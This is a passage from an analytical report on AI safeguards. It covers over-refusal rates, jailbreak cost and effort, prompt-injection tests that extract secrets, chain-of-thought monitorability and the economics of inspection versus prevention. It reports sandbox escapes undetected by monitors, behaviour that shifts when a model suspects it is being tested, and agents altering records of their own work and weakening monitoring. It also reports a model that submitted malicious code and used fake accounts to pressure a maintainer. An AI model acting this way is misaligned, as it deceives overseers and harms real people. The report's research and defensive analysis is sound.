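| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Grok 4.20 refused every clearly harmful request and almost no harmless ones, so a model can do well on both. Its lower score on the riskiest research requests may not be a fault, because those prompts had a legitimate purpose. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, refusals of harmless requests more than doubled. Scores in the other two columns couldn't improve because Opus 4.6 already had 100% in both, and the test didn't measure whether Opus 4.7 was harder to trick.

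Refusals do more damage when a model works in a series of steps, because one refusal can stop the whole job. If a project needed five harmless requests in a row and refusals were independent, Grok 4.20 would complete it about 86% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 13%. Real refusals tend to cluster by type of task, so some projects would finish without a refusal and others would fail every time.

These rates are far higher than a typical user would see, because every request in the test resembles a dangerous one. The same is true of the prompt gate's 10.8% refusal rate on safe prompts in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment. Such figures are useful for comparing models, but an operator must sample its own traffic to estimate f.

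*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests that students made to AI models during a US competition in which they defended live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting evasive and uselessly vague answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing off ways to attack a computer, and 34.3% for analysing malicious software. No model refused to analyse logs. The models date from 2024, so current rates may be quite different.

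Requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for the rest. But a simple list of words predicted refusals little better than chance, while a measure of the whole request's meaning predicted them well. Suiche suspected that Fable 5's classifiers worked by keywords. Campbell and colleagues' result suggests that a model may instead learn to avoid anything close in meaning to an attack, which includes many of the questions defenders ask.

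The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned having permission, with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), and 11.6% of those that didn't. When the researchers removed these phrases from the first group, the rate fell to 13.7%. The models may have learned that attackers often make such claims falsely. Campbell and colleagues add that attackers can switch to models without safeguards, whereas a company's defenders usually have to use the approved one. A refusal during an attack may also leave a system exposed and so contribute to the kind of harm the safeguard was meant to prevent.

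### Who pays when the check is wrong

A provider can respond to a flagged request by refusing it, passing it to a weaker model, or asking for proof that the user is entitled to an answer. The harm from a mistake differs with each response.

| Response | Cost to an honest user | Cost to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The whole answer | Lost custom |
| Reroute | The difference between the two answers, and sometimes a second charge | Maintaining a second model, and some lost custom |
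| Ask for credentials | Time spent applying, or continued blocking if the application fails | Staff to vet applicants |

Anthropic calls rerouting a far better experience than a refusal. If Fable's answer is worth $1 to a user and Opus's is worth $0.80, a wrongful flag costs $0.20 under the formula with rerouting, compared with $1 for a refusal. The 500 false flags in a million exchanges then cost $100 instead of $500. But the provider could flag five times as many honest requests for the same total cost, so rerouting makes it easier to justify a broad classifier like the one Fable 5 had at launch.

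A wrongly blocked user may lose more than the difference in quality between Fable and Opus. After a switch, the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes it back, and when they do, the original request may trigger the classifier again. The checks also cover files and search results, so a user can be downgraded because of text somebody else wrote. If a biology classifier blocks a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic charges for the blocked request as well as for the Opus answer. It does this to make attacks on the safeguards more expensive, but biologists with legitimate requests also pay. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, because its cybersecurity classifiers make more mistakes.

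According to the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic's programming interface blocks a flagged request and returns a reason unless the developer has set up a fallback to reroute it. If a bank's developers forgot to set one up, a customer whose message triggered a classifier might get no answer.

Providers can lose business when users get tired of being downgraded. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. This gives Anthropic a commercial reason to reduce them, but Anthropic won't bear the full harm to users who have no better alternative.

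Rerouting a request to a weaker model makes it safer only if that model lacks the dangerous ability. A weaker model plausibly can't design a virus, but any model with access to the bank's refund tool can pay the wrong person. The bank would have to pass doubtful refunds to its staff, whose time costs much more than running a second model.

A provider that asks for credentials has to check them outside the conversation, because it has good reason to doubt a user who just claims to have permission. Anthropic described in 2025 how it manually vetted users before exempting them from its weapons classifiers, looking at whether their organisation was legitimate, whether they complied with its policies and how well they protected information. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges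 that its standard safeguards can create "high friction for some researchers".

Those researchers may have to wait for access. In June 2026, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers could join its access programme within weeks. By September, it had enrolled its first participants but had not opened the programme to scientists generally. Only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the latest model is available to vetted organisations, and security teams can now apply to use advanced abilities on several other models.

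With credentials, an approved user bears one cost at the start instead of a cost on every flagged request. If applying took $500 worth of a laboratory's time and each wrongful downgrade cost $1, the application would pay for itself after preventing 500 downgrades. A busy virology group might reach that number within weeks, but a family doctor who asks one flagged question a month would need more than 40 years.

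## How each strategy fares against people who try to defeat it

The comparison with factories is weakest here because some of the people who use AI systems learn from what gets through. A defective bracket has the same flaw whether inspection is strict or lax, and one defective bracket getting through does not help the next one do so.

The bank's refund check blocked 16 of 20 frauds in a week and missed four. Suppose those four fraudsters tell others what worked, and half of the next week's 20 frauds copy them. The check will miss all ten copies and about two of the other ten, so its miss rate rises from 20% to 60% even though the check is the same.

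The base rate is not stable either. Deming's television maker could safely stop testing its circuits because they would keep failing at the same rate. If the bank stopped checking refunds because fraud had become rare, fraudsters would eventually notice, and fraud would become common again. Deming's rule is meant for a fixed defect rate, but the fraud rate depends partly on whether the bank checks.

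Control charts can mislead for the same reason. In the second week the check blocks eight frauds instead of 16, so on a chart of blocked frauds, fraud would appear to have halved, even though the number of frauds the bank paid had risen from four to 12. The bank needs a measure independent of the check, such as an audit of a random sample of paid refunds. Using inspection to correct the process can also be more useful here than in a factory, because one caught attack may reveal a method that dozens of people are about to use.

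Adding checks helps less than the earlier arithmetic implies. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 1%, but that is the chance of success for a single attempt. An attacker who can make 300 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one past both checks, and can then repeat the one that worked.

### Trades that already had opponents

Some inspectors have always faced people who wanted them to fail. A supplier who knows which items a customer will inspect can make sure those are good, which is one reason to sample at random. Airport screeners look for things people have hidden, and the authorities test them by sending colleagues through with mock weapons. Counterfeiters make old or inferior electronic parts look new, and they improve their imitations as buyers learn what to look for. Buyers can respond with more tests. They can also take the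 preventive measure of buying only from the manufacturer or its authorised distributors, which doesn't depend on anyone spotting a fake.

These trades have an advantage over AI providers because failure has serious consequences for their opponents. A smuggler whom screeners catch may go to prison, and one who succeeds still has to carry the next bag through in person. Someone attacking a chatbot can try thousands of times from home, see each result at once, and share whatever works with strangers.

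### A short list of secrets

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences against an automated attacker that tried to extract three secret codes placed in a model's instructions. The attacker made ten attempts per round, for up to 500 rounds, and used the results of each round to plan the next.

| Defence | Round in which disclosure became nearly complete |
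|---|---|
| Filter on incoming prompts | 39 |
| Security rules in the model's instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Telling the model that its instructions outrank the user | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the instructions | 277 |
| Fixed-rule check on replies | None in 500 rounds |
| All of these together | None in 500 rounds |

Short tests would have missed most of this leakage. After 25 rounds, all five of the defences that later failed had begun to leak, but none had failed completely. The one that lasted longest had a worst score of 0.05 at that point, on a scale where 1 means full disclosure, and 0.95 by round 277. Past miss rates predicted later ones poorly because the attacker improved while the defence stayed the same.

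The check on replies is ordinary software that blocks any response containing text from the model's instructions. In repeated runs it let no leaks through in 15,000 attempts. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attempts, or 30,000 in total, so the figure may apply to each of the two set-ups that included the check.) Deep and colleagues explain that attackers cannot persuade the program as they can the model, because it only compares strings. It also has only a few strings to look for, whereas the filter on prompts had to recognise an unlimited number of ways of asking for the secrets.

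The perfect score is weaker evidence for output inspection over a preventive gate than it seems, because Deep and colleagues used exact matching both to block leaks and to count them. A reply that gave a secret away in some other form would have passed the check and not been counted as a leak. They acknowledge this and suggest adding a second check based on meaning. Most of the team work for Swept AI, a company that tests AI systems for security, and the paper recommends the company's product.

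The paper's claim that every defence relying on the model broke also needs qualifying. When the team removed the reply check from the combined set-up, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, and the worst scored 0.10. One complete secret counts for 0.30, so no reply contained any of the three codes word for word. The defences that failed individually therefore protected the codes when combined, at least for 5,000 attempts.

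The bank could use a fixed-rule check for staff passwords or account numbers, because it can list exactly what must never appear. Better still, as Deep and colleagues recommend, it could keep passwords out of the model's instructions and leave them in the software that issues refunds, so that the model never receives them and can't reveal them.

Most harmful output can't be listed this way. "Yes, that's right" may disclose a neighbour's overdraft, and dangerous technical advice can take any number of forms. A check for such harm has to judge meaning, so an attacker can look for cases it misjudges. Paid testers eventually found serious failures in every version of Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. Fixed rules on actions do better because the bank can list the actions it allows. The £100 cap and CaMeL's control over an agent's plan both work without recognising an attack.

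Newer models may also be harder to manipulate than the one in this study, Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. OpenAI tested "dots", its always-on agents, with hostile emails written by an automated attacker. In one test, the attacker repeatedly revised a single email in response to the agent's behaviour. None of its 2,638 attempts across 100 runs succeeded. In another test, the agents received 16,600 hostile emails mixed in with ordinary ones, and none of those attacks succeeded either.

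These results are good evidence of resistance to a quick attack. But the first test averaged only about 26 attempts per email, while even the weakest defence in the table took nearly 400 attempts to fail completely. The tasks also differ, since OpenAI's attacker was trying to get an agent to take an unauthorised action and could reach the agent only by email.

### What theory rules out

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no general method for building filters works for every model. In their main theorem, which is about prompt filters, they show that for any sufficiently varied supply of innocent prompts, there is a model and a supply of harmful prompts for it such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

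The theorem assumes that the filter's designers can query the model but not look inside it, and that the filter must let innocent prompts through. It also makes the cryptographic assumption that certain problems cannot be solved with less than a set amount of computation. The condition on speed is realistic, because a filter as powerful as the model would need about as much computation to run, and somebody would then have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

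A second theorem shows that output inspection can fail even when the filter runs for longer than the model. For every model there is another, about equally fast, whose harmful replies no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's replies. This result matters only where harm is hard to judge. Ball and colleagues point out that an output filter is trivial to build if anyone can easily tell whether a reply is harmful, as with a short list of secret codes.

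Both theorems prove that such models exist, not that any company has built one. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but they respond that seemingly artificial weaknesses in cryptography have led to real losses, citing the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. That example shows that some theoretical weaknesses matter in practice, but not that this one will. Neither theorem gives a miss rate for any real filter, so a developer can't use them to decide whether a particular classifier is worth having.

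These results rule out a guarantee that outside filters will be enough for every model, however badly it behaves. Two of the tools described earlier fall outside the main theorem. An activation probe reads the model's internal state, which the theorem assumes a filter can't do, though this doesn't prove that a probe would succeed. A cap on refunds doesn't depend on distinguishing harmful prompts from innocent ones.

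### How much effort an attack takes

If no filter is perfect, the practical way to measure a safeguard is by how much work it takes to defeat. The UK AI Security Institute has its own experts attack leading systems, with the developers' cooperation, to look for a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two systems released six months apart. Using a weakness that was already public, an expert took about 10 minutes to get the first system to answer requests about biological misuse. Getting the second to do so took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new method.

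The trend is encouraging, but the evidence for it comes from two systems and one subject, biology, which is among the most heavily defended. Basic, widely known methods still worked on other recent systems, and open-weight models remained especially hard to protect. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The Decoder reports that in AISI's 2026 test of GPT-5.5, testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. The drop from seven hours to six doesn't show that safeguards got worse, because the two tests covered different subjects. AISI had found that weaknesses were often much easier to discover outside biology, so six hours for cybersecurity may be an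 improvement.

These hours also don't measure how long a criminal would need. When AISI tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards and enforcement during the tests so the testers could examine one part at a time. An outsider would lack this help and might lose their account partway through. But a provider faces many attackers at once, and only one has to succeed and share the result.

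FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimated how much it costs to attack a model successfully. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it describes running the same automated attacks on four leading models to look for a method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. Finding such a method for the weakest model cost an estimated $58. FAR.AI found none for the two strongest, and estimated that an attacker would have to spend more than $14,000. These estimates are for an attacker who puts in little effort, and an expert could probably find more weaknesses for the same money.

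### Raising the price

Even a low miss rate gives little protection if attackers can keep trying. In November 2026, Gray Swan estimated that a single attempt to defeat a model's safeguards against chemical misuse had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra and 95% against Neon. Real attempts resemble one another, so the true figures are probably lower, but repeated attempts still improve an attacker's chances.

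Account bans limit the number of attempts. Suppose a provider closes an account after three failed attempts. At a 1.4% success rate per attempt, each account gives the attacker about a 4% chance, so one success takes 24 accounts on average. If anyone can open a new account in a minute, the bans are only a nuisance. If each account needs a verified identity that costs $50 to obtain dishonestly, one success costs about $1,200. Bans and identity checks therefore work much better together than separately.

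Bans can also affect honest users. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of exchanges, someone with 2,000 exchanges a year will average one false flag a year. A rule that closed accounts after three flags in a year would ban about 8% of such users, and a much larger share of biologists. A provider can avoid many of these bans by having a person review the account first, or by responding with something milder.

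OpenAI has chosen a milder response for some accounts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refuses a wider range of requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and monitoring of these users takes in more context to catch misuse spread over several conversations. Identity checks can also loosen safeguards. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI offered verified defenders more precise safeguards for security work and reserved the most permissive version for specialised work, with stronger verification and closer control of accounts.

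Fast repair makes each weakness less useful to an attacker. If a weakness costs $14,000 to find and works for 14,000 requests, each request costs the attacker $1. If the provider fixes it after 100 requests, each costs $140. A separate classifier is easier to repair than the main model, though a repair can cause more false alarms, as happened with Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5.

Developers also try to find weaknesses before attackers do. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6. When somebody reports a weakness, the company reproduces it, fixes it and tests again. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that a response team works around the clock. It also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The company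 retests old weaknesses on each new model, much as Grout and Downs want factories to prevent known faults from recurring.

A team with many jailbreak reports has to decide which to fix first. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a common rating for jailbreaks, modelled on the one that security teams use for software flaws. The rating depends on what an attacker gains from a jailbreak, the range of requests it works on and how much effort it takes to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). A jailbreak that takes an expert a week to exploit for one request can wait longer than one that any user could copy.

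None of this stops an attacker from switching to another model. FAR.AI argues that people will do so when one model refuses them, so public safety depends heavily on the capable model with the weakest safeguards that they can access. A provider that spends heavily on safeguards may therefore push some misuse to its competitors instead of preventing it. The bank does not have this problem, because nobody can collect its refunds by defeating another company's assistant.

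## How each strategy holds up as models become more capable

A check that works today might fail next year even if attackers don't improve, because the model will have changed. Stronger models do more work, and some of that work is harder to judge. But operators can use stronger models to inspect outputs or to prove that software is safe, so progress both helps and harms each strategy.

### More outputs, cheaper inspectors

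The number of harmful outputs that get through is N × b × m, where N is the number of exchanges, b is the base rate of harmful outputs and m is the miss rate. Suppose the bank handles a million exchanges a month, 100 of them harmful, and its check misses 10% of those, so ten get through. If traffic grows tenfold and nothing else changes, 100 get through, and the bank has to cut the miss rate to 1% to return to ten. Adding a second check that also misses 10% would achieve this only if its misses were independent of the first one's.

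Better models can also lower the base rate, b. If the bank's base rate fell as much as the rate in Anthropic's sandbox test did between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, the drop would more than offset a tenfold rise in traffic. But a rate measured in a test may not carry over to real work.

Human reviewers can't keep up with growth on this scale. If the flags from a million exchanges take 49 hours to review, those from ten million take about 490. Software can handle this volume, as Anthropic showed when it had Claude read 9.2 million transcripts to search for break-ins.

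Automated inspection is also becoming much cheaper. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs fell faster. Scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at a rate of 13-fold a year. If the cost of the bank's check fell 13-fold in a year while traffic grew tenfold, the bank would pay about 23% less to inspect everything. It could also keep its budget the same and buy a more capable inspector, which it would probably need because a check of the same quality would let through ten times as much harm at ten times the traffic.

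Developers can also use stronger models to test their checks. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company had only "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could build a method of finding jailbreaks that matched the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. It met the goal in October, with the automated attacker that beat or equalled the best human submissions within two days. Other people could also build such an attacker, but Anthropic can run its own before it deploys a classifier.

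### Work that is harder to judge

A cheaper inspector is useful only if it can recognise a bad output. Checking whether a £60 refund matches a duplicate charge is just as easy when a stronger model issued the refund. But if the bank asked its assistant to rewrite the fraud-detection software, a reviewer might need to know as much as the assistant to spot a subtle flaw. A proof checker avoids this problem because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, but few outputs come with a proof.

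A capable model can also give a convincing account of bad work. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) describes skimming test runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. Fable 5.2's explanations looked so honest that peralice suspected a bug in the grader and nearly overruled it. On a closer look, the grader was right. The model had reported numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference mattered. This supports Anthropic's decision to hide an agent's explanations from the classifier that approves its actions in Claude Code.

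### Reading what a model writes while it works

Many developers monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering or acting. A planned deception may be obvious there even if the action that follows looks routine. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

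*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used 25 expert interviews and other evidence to assess how oversight was likely to change, and warned that it could erode. AISI followed this up in December with *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on AISI's tests of models before release. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

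One of these properties is that models need to write their reasoning down. AISI gave models mathematics problems to solve without any written working. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A mathematics test can't establish whether the same holds for planning, but if it does, a model could plan fairly complicated misconduct without writing any of it down.

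Models also find it hard to control what they write. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this as reassuring. By December, AISI had found that recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so consistently over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

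The causes are hard to avoid because they include ordinary ways of improving a model. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI research which found that models that predict text better before further training also reason better without writing out their steps. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. The research treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale up.

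### Escaping while a monitor watches

AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards, and the model still refused to try in 64% of runs, so about 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape (0.36 × 0.45).

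The 45% is a share of all attempts, including those in which the model didn't get out, so it is not the monitor's miss rate. Mythos 5.2 may have become better at escaping, at avoiding alarms, or both. The trend is not perfectly steady, since the newest model AISI tested, which it calls DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32% of attempts. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

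Developers report that some newer models are harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's description of a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, and Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors. OpenAI's agents also tried to alter records of their own work and weaken the monitoring of internal jobs. Inspection still worked in these cases, since the agents' reasoning was readable at the time and the research group METR found no evidence that they had successfully disguised it.

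### When a model suspects a test

Inspectors usually have to test a model to learn how often it misbehaves, and newer models often notice that they are being tested. In 96% of cases in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

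This is a problem for measured defect rates if a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Let s be the share of test runs in which it does, d₁ its defect rate in those runs, and d₂ its defect rate in the others. The test then measures

s × d₁ + (1 − s) × d₂.

Suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of test runs (s = 96%), and misbehaves 1% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The measured rate of misbehavior is 1.4%. If the model is suspicious of only 10% of customers' requests, its rate with customers is 9.1%, nearly seven times as high. More test runs won't correct this error. A thousand runs would include only about 40 in which the model didn't suspect a test, and even if it behaved well in all 40, its rate of misbehavior when unsuspecting could plausibly be as high as 7%.

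The 96% alone doesn't show that any such error exists. A model could suspect a test every time and still behave as it would otherwise. cheema (2026) calls this property evaluation invariance in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Researchers can look for it by changing what a model believes while keeping the task the same. In peralice's experiment, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, so it shows that the effect can be large but not how common it is.

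Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models, acting as agents, responded to a warning, restriction or obstacle in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or a false one moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

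The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the line that peralice added disclosed to Fable 5.2 both that it was being tested and that the test measured agent behaviour. A model's behaviour may therefore depend more on the purpose it infers for a test than on whether it detects the test. So for the bank, a measured rate of 2% could be too high or too low, and the error could change when the supplier releases a new model. A control chart that combined test results from the old and new models could show an improvement that customers never experience.

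### Bad results count for more than good ones

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs of a hacking exercise. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. Newer models behaved better when researchers tested them. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models noticing they were being tested.

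AISI had met the same difficulty in earlier tests, in which Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research. AISI said it could not rule out that the models had behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

A bad test result is more informative than a good one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which might make the behaviour seem harmless in reality. The paper found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that the people it attacked were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Tests of models from other companies produced similar results.

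Inspecting real traffic avoids part of the problem, because there is no test for the model to detect. But the model may detect the monitor. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored.

### Translating a model's internal state

If models write down less of what they are doing, an inspector can look at their activations, the numbers they compute internally. Each activation probe described earlier scores one kind of harm, which somebody has to define in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that uses two copies of the model to turn activations into sentences. The first copy writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to reproduce the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for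 a close match, so the first copy has to put useful information into its description. If it wrote "a question about banking" every time, the second copy could not tell one activation from another.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, and a plausible description may be wrong. The team therefore checked its findings with other methods. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Automated investigators with the tool were also better at finding what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately made misbehave.

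Anthropic now uses such tools to measure models' awareness of being tested. According to cheema, internal evidence linked a suspicion of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic did not report whether those choices improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much, so nobody can use the 43% to correct a measured defect rate.

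In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, gave this kind of work priority over its older aim of explaining neural networks completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives declining monitorability as one reason, noting that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that translate internal activity into text are already the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. They are the best answer to the loss of readable reasoning, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

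### Withheld knowledge and open models

Leaving knowledge out of a model becomes less effective if the model can work it out or look it up. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could already use dangerous biological information from abstracts in the prompt, and a stronger model with a search tool should be able to combine many such sources. Skills are even harder to withhold. Because Claude is good at reading code, it found software bugs that had gone undetected for years. No filter could have prevented this by removing descriptions of the bugs from its training data, because there were none.

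A model may be unable to deduce an experimental result it has never seen, such as whether a particular change makes a virus spread more easily. Filtering training data should therefore stay effective longer for experimental results than for skills such as programming. O'Brien and colleagues' models were small, so their results can't show how much of the filtered information a leading model could reconstruct.

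Restricting access works for less time, because open-weight models catch up within six to twelve months, by O'Brien and colleagues' estimate. Prices also fall. At Epoch AI's rate, the price of using a capability drops to about a quarter after six months and a thirteenth after twelve, so an attacker who waits may get it cheaply and without restrictions. The provider's restrictions then mainly affect honest users, who still have to apply for access or put up with refusals.

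Attackers already get around providers' gates. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. Using open models avoids a provider's gate altogether, while resold access gets attackers through it on another person's account.

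But the agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent rather than new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. This is evidence for preventive controls around the target and against relying on gates around the attacker's model. A fraudster with an open model may be able to call the bank's assistant thousands of times a day, but the bank's caps on single and total refunds still hold.

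### Limits and proofs

Permission limits do not depend on judging a model's output, so they restrict a highly capable model as firmly as a weak one. After the incident with Mythos 5, AISI (2026) concluded that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. It had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and tightened that access before resuming. AISI also added real-time monitoring, so it did not rely on limits alone.

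More capable models can also get past limits by finding holes in the software that enforces them. A sandbox is itself a set of limits, and Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox in at least 45% of its attempts. Defenders can use the same skill, because models that are good at finding bugs also make software proofs take much less work. A bank could have a model look for holes in its refund software and then prove that none of a certain kind remain. The proof would stay valid however capable the next assistant was, as long as the software and the conditions assumed in the proof did not change.

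As models become more capable, operators also have more reason to loosen limits. A bank has little reason to let an unreliable assistant do more than refund £60, but letting a very good one settle disputes of £5,000 could save a lot of staff time. Each new permission leaves more for the remaining checks to cover. However, CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks less for the two strongest models than for the average model, so better models may be able to do more work within the same limits.

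### What would settle the question

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. Answering most open questions about the two strategies requires repeating such measurements on each new generation of models.

| Measurement for each new generation | Result that favours inspection | Result that favours prevention |
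|---|---|---|
| Share of planted harmful actions that the latest monitor misses | It falls faster than traffic grows | It rises, or falls more slowly than traffic grows |
| Difference between defect rates in tests and in similar real work | Small and stable | Large, or different for each model |
| Escapes from a sandbox with the monitor turned off | Common | Rare, especially where developers have proved the software safe |
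| Time until an open-weight model matches a restricted capability | Weeks | A year or more |
| Withheld knowledge that filtered models of increasing size can recover | More with each increase in size | About the same at every size |

Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is beginning to track the gap between tests and real use directly. AISI's sandbox experiment could separate skill at escaping from skill at avoiding alarms if AISI also reported the escapes that the monitor caught.

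The first measurement needs two controls. The false rejection rate has to stay the same, since a monitor can always catch more by flagging more. Researchers should also test each new model against both the old monitor and the new one, to see whether monitors are improving as fast as models. Suppose the old monitor missed 10% of the old model's harmful actions and misses 30% of the new model's, while the new monitor misses 8%. The monitor has improved slightly faster than the model. But if traffic has grown tenfold and the share of actions that are harmful has not changed, eight times as many harmful actions get through as before.
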